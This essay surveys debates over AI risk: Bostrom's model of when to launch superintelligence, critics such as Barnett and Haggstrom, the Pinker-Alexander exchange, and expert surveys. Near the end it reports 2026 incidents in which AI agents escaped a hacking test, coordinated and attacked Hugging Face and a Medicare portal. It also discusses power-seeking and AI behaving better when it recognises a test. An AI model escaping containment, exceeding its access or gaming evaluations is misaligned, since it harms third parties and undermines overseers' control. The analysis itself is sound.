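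According to Bostrom's summary, Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, so they can justify a much larger risk. This explains why Bostrom's limits are so high. It also means that most of the case for accepting a large risk depends on medicine. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life should be much more cautious, however rich it would make everyone.

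Jones also argued, with Robert Hall in 2007, that societies should spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra goods do. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he extended the argument to safety in general and found that it can be best to restrain growth or to direct research towards saving lives. Suppose a person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. At the same rate, she would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance, if she had the money. A country of such people should be willing to spend a great deal on AI safety even if nobody cared about future generations. Some of that spending could make the risk fall faster, which would shorten the wait.

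### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, who expects a peaceful AI takeover to be good or at worst neutral, also argues against slowing AI down. He thinks we should judge AI policy by its effects over the coming decades, as we judge policy on housing or war. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years, so he gives little weight to claims about the next billion years. He also thinks AIs that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Killing eight billion people would still be terrible, but he thinks it should be weighed against the billions of lives that AI could save or improve.

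Barnett thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay for a one-point cut would not be. He estimates that ten years of delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. Bostrom's daily figure puts the total at about 620 million. Both numbers are far higher than the 80 million lives that a one-point cut in risk would save in expectation.

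About 0.8% of people die each year. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.8 percentage points. This assumes that AI would eventually prevent nearly every death. If it prevented half of them, the break-even reduction would be 0.4 points. Both of Barnett's examples are far from the break-even point, so they don't settle the cases people actually argue about. If the risk were 10% and a year of research removed a tenth of it, the risk would fall by one point, and the delay would save slightly more lives than were lost by waiting.

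Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Like e/acc's supporters, he relies on trial and error to make technology safe, and he thinks a pause would interrupt that process. He also objects that governments can enforce a pause only by coercion, and he thinks people should be free to innovate by default. If he is right about the risk and how to reduce it, delay would lead to more deaths and do little to improve safety. But the freedom to innovate does not obviously include the freedom to endanger everyone else, and the dispute is about whether AI does endanger everyone.

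His argument from ignorance of the distant future is weaker. Extinction is one of the few events whose long-term effects are easy to predict, because if everyone dies this century there will be no people in the next. We also can't be sure that the AIs that replaced us would have lives worth living, which is a further reason not to hand them the future by accident.

### Future people, ordinary wishes and consent

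In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom for leaving out future generations. Including them can give a very different answer. Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, looks for the launch date that gives humanity as a whole the best chance of surviving. The reasoning is nearly the same as before, but what counts against waiting is now the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If that chance is 0.1% and *k* is 0.1, the risk from AI should fall to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, before anyone launches. Starting from 50%, that takes 39 years instead of nine and a half. At the death rate in Bostrom's basic model, over 60% of the people now alive would be dead by then.

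Most people's concerns probably lie between these extremes. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the basic model, this fairly small sacrifice would let them wait about 20 years, and the risk at launch would be 7% instead of 19%.

In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. He also noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none, and that governments already plan for nuclear waste to stay buried for centuries. The critics are right, but that doesn't show people would sacrifice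 as much for the distant future as Binder's calculation requires.

Besides a long life for themselves, people now alive want their children to flourish, and many want humanity to continue after they are gone. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young would hurry for their grandparents' sake. No opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but if he is right, a calculation based on length of life does not reflect what most people want. Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes, and would deal with the wish for humanity to continue in a separate analysis that includes future generations.

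The calculation would also change if superintelligence were more likely to arrive safely, or if medicine improved without it. Bostrom allows that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most of them could expect to live that long. One critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The omission matters because Amodei expects AI to compress decades of medical progress into a few years. If AI systems well short of superintelligence could do even part of that, far fewer people would die because of the wait.

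Surgeons ask for their patients' consent before operating, and Haggstrom complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built a superintelligence, but not everyone, because he says requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. A majority vote in favor would still expose a large minority to a risk they had refused, and a majority vote against would leave some dying patients without a cure they would have gambled on. Both groups should be taken seriously, and the fact that any vote would override one of them doesn't excuse a company for consulting neither.

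Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of making a reckless case while keeping it deniable, since Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy and leaves out important factors. But he also writes in the paper's abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and a minister in a hurry could easily take that as advice.

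## Whether past technology predicts how AI will go

Bostrom's formulas give the best time to launch advanced AI only after someone estimates the risk of disaster. People who think the risk is low often argue from history that earlier generations also feared new machines, yet their descendants live longer and better than anyone before them.

### The record and its costs

The psychologist Steven Pinker made figures like these famous in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The recent ones come from the United Nations and the World Bank.

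| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | About 43% (1800) | 3.7% (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 32 years (1900) | About 73 years |
| People living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices | About 43% (1990) | About 10% (2025) |

Most of these gains would have been impossible without technology, though somebody also had to pay for the vaccines and lay the water pipes.

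Technology has also made some things much worse. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens from factory farms. Burning fossil fuels has warmed the planet, and 2024 was about 1.5°C hotter than the late nineteenth century. Nuclear weapons have nearly been launched by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, but he was partly guessing.

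Someone who counts only human welfare can still call the record good so far. But factory farming shows that a technology can benefit those who control it while making others miserable, which matters if people may one day not be in control. The nuclear near-misses are a separate concern, because a graph of child mortality would have looked just as encouraging the day before a nuclear war.

### What survivors can learn from having survived

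The argument from history is that AI will probably make life better because new technologies mostly have, often despite dire warnings. One problem is that nobody could look back on a history that ended in extinction, so any record we can examine leaves out that outcome. Another is that AI may act on its own, unlike vaccines or steam engines.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI risk, begins with American physicists in 1945 asking whether an atomic test could set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not. Our survival shows that they were right, but it is little evidence of how careful they were, since we would also have survived if they had skipped the calculation. Their confidence was justified because they understood the nuclear reactions involved, and no record of earlier bombs could have replaced that understanding.

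Suppose a hundred civilisations each develop ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 20% chance of destroying the civilisation that develops it. About 11 of the hundred survive all ten. Historians in those 11 civilisations can truthfully write that every prediction of doom was wrong, but the next equally dangerous technology will destroy about two of the 11.

Philosophers disagree about what the historians should conclude. Suppose they at first thought it equally likely that such technologies were harmless or that each carried the 20% risk. If they treat their survival as ordinary evidence, they should be about 90% confident that the technologies are harmless. If they think it is no evidence either way, because they could not have observed anything else, they should stay at 50%. Even on the first view, a short run without disaster is only weak evidence against smaller risks.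 Ten technologies in a row would cause no disaster 35% of the time if each carried a 10% chance of one.

This objection applies to extinctions, which leave no survivors to observe them, but not to disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect to find several such disasters in the record, and industrial accidents have never killed people on anything like that scale. So history gives some evidence that most technologies are not that dangerous, though it doesn't show whether AI is like most technologies.

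### Pinker and Alexander on what intelligence is

That question recurs throughout an exchange between Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September 2026. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks formal debates reward zingers more than truth, but he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered in October, and Pinker published a much longer essay on 23 November.

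Pinker objects that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment, however clever it is.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that its successors will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass humans. He adds that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which is the basis of IQ tests, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. AI models seem to show the same pattern, since the ones that translate best are also best at writing sonnets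 and forecasting political events.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* takes a position close to Pinker's. It objects that when some forecasters compare successive models to a preschooler, a schoolchild and a clever teenager, they measure progress only if the distance between those stages lies along one dimension, which nobody has shown. The objection is fair, but Alexander's argument doesn't need a precise scale. A country can lose a war to a stronger neighbour even though military power isn't a single quantity either. Control over AI depends on whether it becomes better than people at such things as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Pinker is right that experiments take time, but human scientists have always worked under that limit and still invented nuclear weapons.

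Alexander also brings up Pinker's forecasts. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes a 2022 email debate in which Pinker and several others were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two, than by its abilities. According to Alexander, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". These misses are a good reason not to trust his sense of where progress will stop, but they aren't evidence that capable AI will be dangerous. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but he sees no reason why it should do so below the human level.

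### Whether a capable system would seek power

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He has mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In his view, some animals evolved a drive to dominate because dominant animals left more offspring, but engineers have no reason to build that drive into a machine.

A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objects that this overlooks *instrumental convergence*, the idea that money, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. A system could then seek power without enjoying it, as someone might want a driving licence without enjoying driving. Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that this is why people who fear AI don't think it needs malice to kill us. Their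 usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything we need.

Pinker's point about lust for domination doesn't answer that argument. But the argument shows only that a system with a goal would have a reason to gain power. Whether it would act on that reason depends on how far ahead it plans, whether it prioritizes finishing the job over obeying, and whether it expects to be stopped. Many ambitious people would benefit from more power but never try to seize it, some because they think it would be wrong and others because they expect to fail.

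*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, describes both men's later positions. In it, Pinker regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity supplied by people as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over power to AI themselves. The safeguard works only while people run the chip factories and power stations, and under gradual disempowerment they would stop doing so.

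### Predictions of doom that failed

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists catastrophes predicted within living memory, including nuclear war, poisonous pollution, mass starvation from overpopulation and a planet too hot to live on. None has ended civilisation so far. Such fears are fairly recent. Almost nobody in the early Industrial Revolution worried that technology would end civilisation, and Benjamin Franklin hoped balloons might convince kings of the folly of war. The article suggests that a common pattern may explain how these fears spread, but accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning.

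The list of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust a prediction supported by little more than a vivid story. But no such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. Some of the failures are also poor evidence that the danger was imaginary. Famines became rarer partly because plant breeders, alarmed by population growth, developed better wheat and rice. Predictions of nuclear war failed partly because of the Soviet officer's guess.

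In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticizes a more recent prediction. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, has an ending in which an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker points out that 2027 was only about six weeks away, and that Alexander and his co-writers had called it the most likely year. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. They had called 2027 the most likely year for very capable AI to arrive, and their median estimates were later. The scenario hasn't failed yet, but it will join Palladium's list if AI is still well short of that level in 2030.

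Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that predictions that AI will "destroy humanity" sound much more plausible when "destroy" is replaced with "save". AI might design a universal vaccine or help deflect an asteroid. But the two predictions are compatible, because an AI that could design such a vaccine could probably also design a virus.

### Safety as part of ordinary engineering

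Pinker also thinks engineers make things safe as a matter of course. In *Enlightenment Now* he quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down". They just call it building bridges. But Russell is one of the best-known people warning about AI, and he meant that his field should work like civil engineering, not that it already does.

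Persuasion likewise compares AI with railways, aviation and nuclear energy, which governments made safer through clear standards. Flying became very safe because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their planes and procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence's first disaster would leave nobody alive to investigate it. An AI might also behave better when it recognises a test, which would make inspecting it less reliable than inspecting a bridge.

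In practice, the two men may agree more than their tone suggests. Robbins reads both as thinking that AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they do, and Alexander wants limits on computing power. But she also reads Alexander as seeing only two ways forward, successful alignment research or a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours, so his opposition to a ban seems to depend on whether the research succeeds.

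The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worked out the engineering view more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products, and they expect the last step to take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the whole building around them. They expect hospitals and courts to adopt AI slowly too, since mistakes there can do serious harm and the law requires care.

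Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit what each system can access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to shut it down, much as companies already control machines and employees, rather than rely on giving AI the right goals. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, because that concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if one of those developers fails. In later work they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. In a joint statement with *AI 2027* authors, they also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They don't expect it soon, so much of the dispute is about timing.

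Their account of adoption is persuasive for hospitals but less so for software, where, as Singal notes, a growing share of programmers already supervise AI agents instead of writing code. And adopting AI slowly doesn't protect a hospital if someone else's AI attacks its computers.

### Dangers that come from understanding itself

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) thinks the debate focuses too much on whether AI will obey. As people understand the world better, they gain more power to improve it and to damage it, and ever smaller groups gain that power. He asks whether science will eventually find a *recipe for ruin*, a way for a small group with ordinary education and resources to do catastrophic damage to humanity.

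Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. But before physicists understood chain reactions, the idea of destroying a city by bringing two lumps of metal together would have seemed absurd. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, told the American president that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks that science will probably find recipes for ruin if today's institutions stay as they are, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery. Even an entirely obedient superintelligence could do terrible harm if it worked for a doomsday cult. So on his view, showing that AI would never rebel would remove only part of the danger.

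He concedes that he can't prove this and gives three reasons why proof is hard. If people can already describe a danger in detail, discovering it doesn't take a superhuman mind. A convincing warning would lead people to prevent the harm. And responsible people hesitate to publish detailed plans for catastrophe. These reasons explain well why evidence would be scarce if he is right, but someone raising a false alarm could give all of them too.

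Bostrom makes a similar argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it, and no ball can be put back. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make nuclear weapons in a kitchen. Other black balls might give powerful states an incentive to strike first, or give millions of people an incentive to each do a little damage, as in a much worse version of climate change.

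Bostrom hypothesizes that, if invention continues, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. The remedies he considers are global government and much stronger policing, including constant surveillance of everyone, though he knows these could lock in a bad outcome.

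In the urn model, a good record can mislead even without unusual luck. If one ball in a thousand is black, a civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving its first hundred draws, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand, and a 5% chance of surviving three thousand. AI that speeds up research would make people draw faster. But real inventions don't come in a random order. Nielsen points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what already exists, such as immunity to a disease or a defence against missiles. People can therefore make some inventions less dangerous by developing the defence first, as Buterin recommends.

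Nielsen nonetheless calls himself an optimist, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "for progress there is no cure". Von Neumann thought people had a talent for getting through such trials, and that safety would depend on many small, correct decisions. Nielsen agrees that people have done surprisingly well so far. He would leave the problem to later generations if he didn't expect superintelligence to speed everything up.

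A New York Times editorial drew a more hopeful lesson from nuclear weapons, arguing that society can restrain a dangerous invention "once it decides to". Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* replies that making this decision is the hard part. It cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who thought that people had become able to make things whose effects they couldn't imagine. People have no image of losing control of a superintelligence comparable to the familiar pictures of mushroom clouds.

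### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, the claim that AI may act on its own rested mostly on theory and laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. According to Singal, OpenAI didn't notice the attack until Hugging Face reported it. News broke in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

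People who fear AI see this as instrumental convergence. The agents took access to other people's computers because it was useful for their task, without any desire to dominate. They also cooperated in a way that nobody had planned. The victim had to raise the alarm, which counts against the hope that developers will catch early failures, though this was a failure of monitoring, which engineers know how to improve.

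Sceptics draw a different conclusion. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) argues that the Medicare breach is a mundane danger that the labs make worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, discusses the Hugging Face attack with Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. Kaplan doesn't rule out that AI could end humanity, but he likens that risk to hostile aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison seems weaker since July, because AI has now broken into computers, whereas hostile aliens are still hypothetical.

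The incidents are limited evidence for either side. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they had been set up to break into things, and no one has shown that they tried to hold on to power afterwards. How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that advanced AI would be very hard to control. If she expected an incident like this with 80% probability in that case and 40% otherwise, she should now raise her 20% to 33%. Someone who expected ordinary software accidents of this kind whether or not AI was hard to control has no reason to change her estimate. OpenAI has since withheld its latest model over safety concerns, which believers in trial and error can count as evidence for their view.

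### What AI researchers expect

Because the historical record is so hard to apply, many people turn to experts. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and it published the results in September 2026. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) also reports that 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

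The previous edition, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance. Most respondents, then, believed neither that AI would be good by default nor that it would certainly kill everyone.

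The exact percentages aren't very reliable. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, but 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause it. The second event is included in the first and can't be more likely, so the wording must have affected the answers. Only about 15% of the researchers invited that year took part, and nobody knows how worried the other 85% were.

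Knowing how to build an AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to the world. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Robbins complains that journalists treat insiders' estimates with awe and ask too little about where they come from. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". The wide disagreement among well-informed people supports Robbins's criticism. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, isn't worried.

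Alexander uses the survey more modestly, to answer people who think the warnings are a corporate plot to sell AI or keep out competitors. Most of the respondents were academics with no company to promote, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared LeCun's award, are both alarmed. The survey is good evidence against such a plot, but a government can't use it to determine whether the risk is 2% or 20%. In Bostrom's basic model, a 2% risk would justify launching at once, while a 20% risk could justify waiting if research were reducing it.
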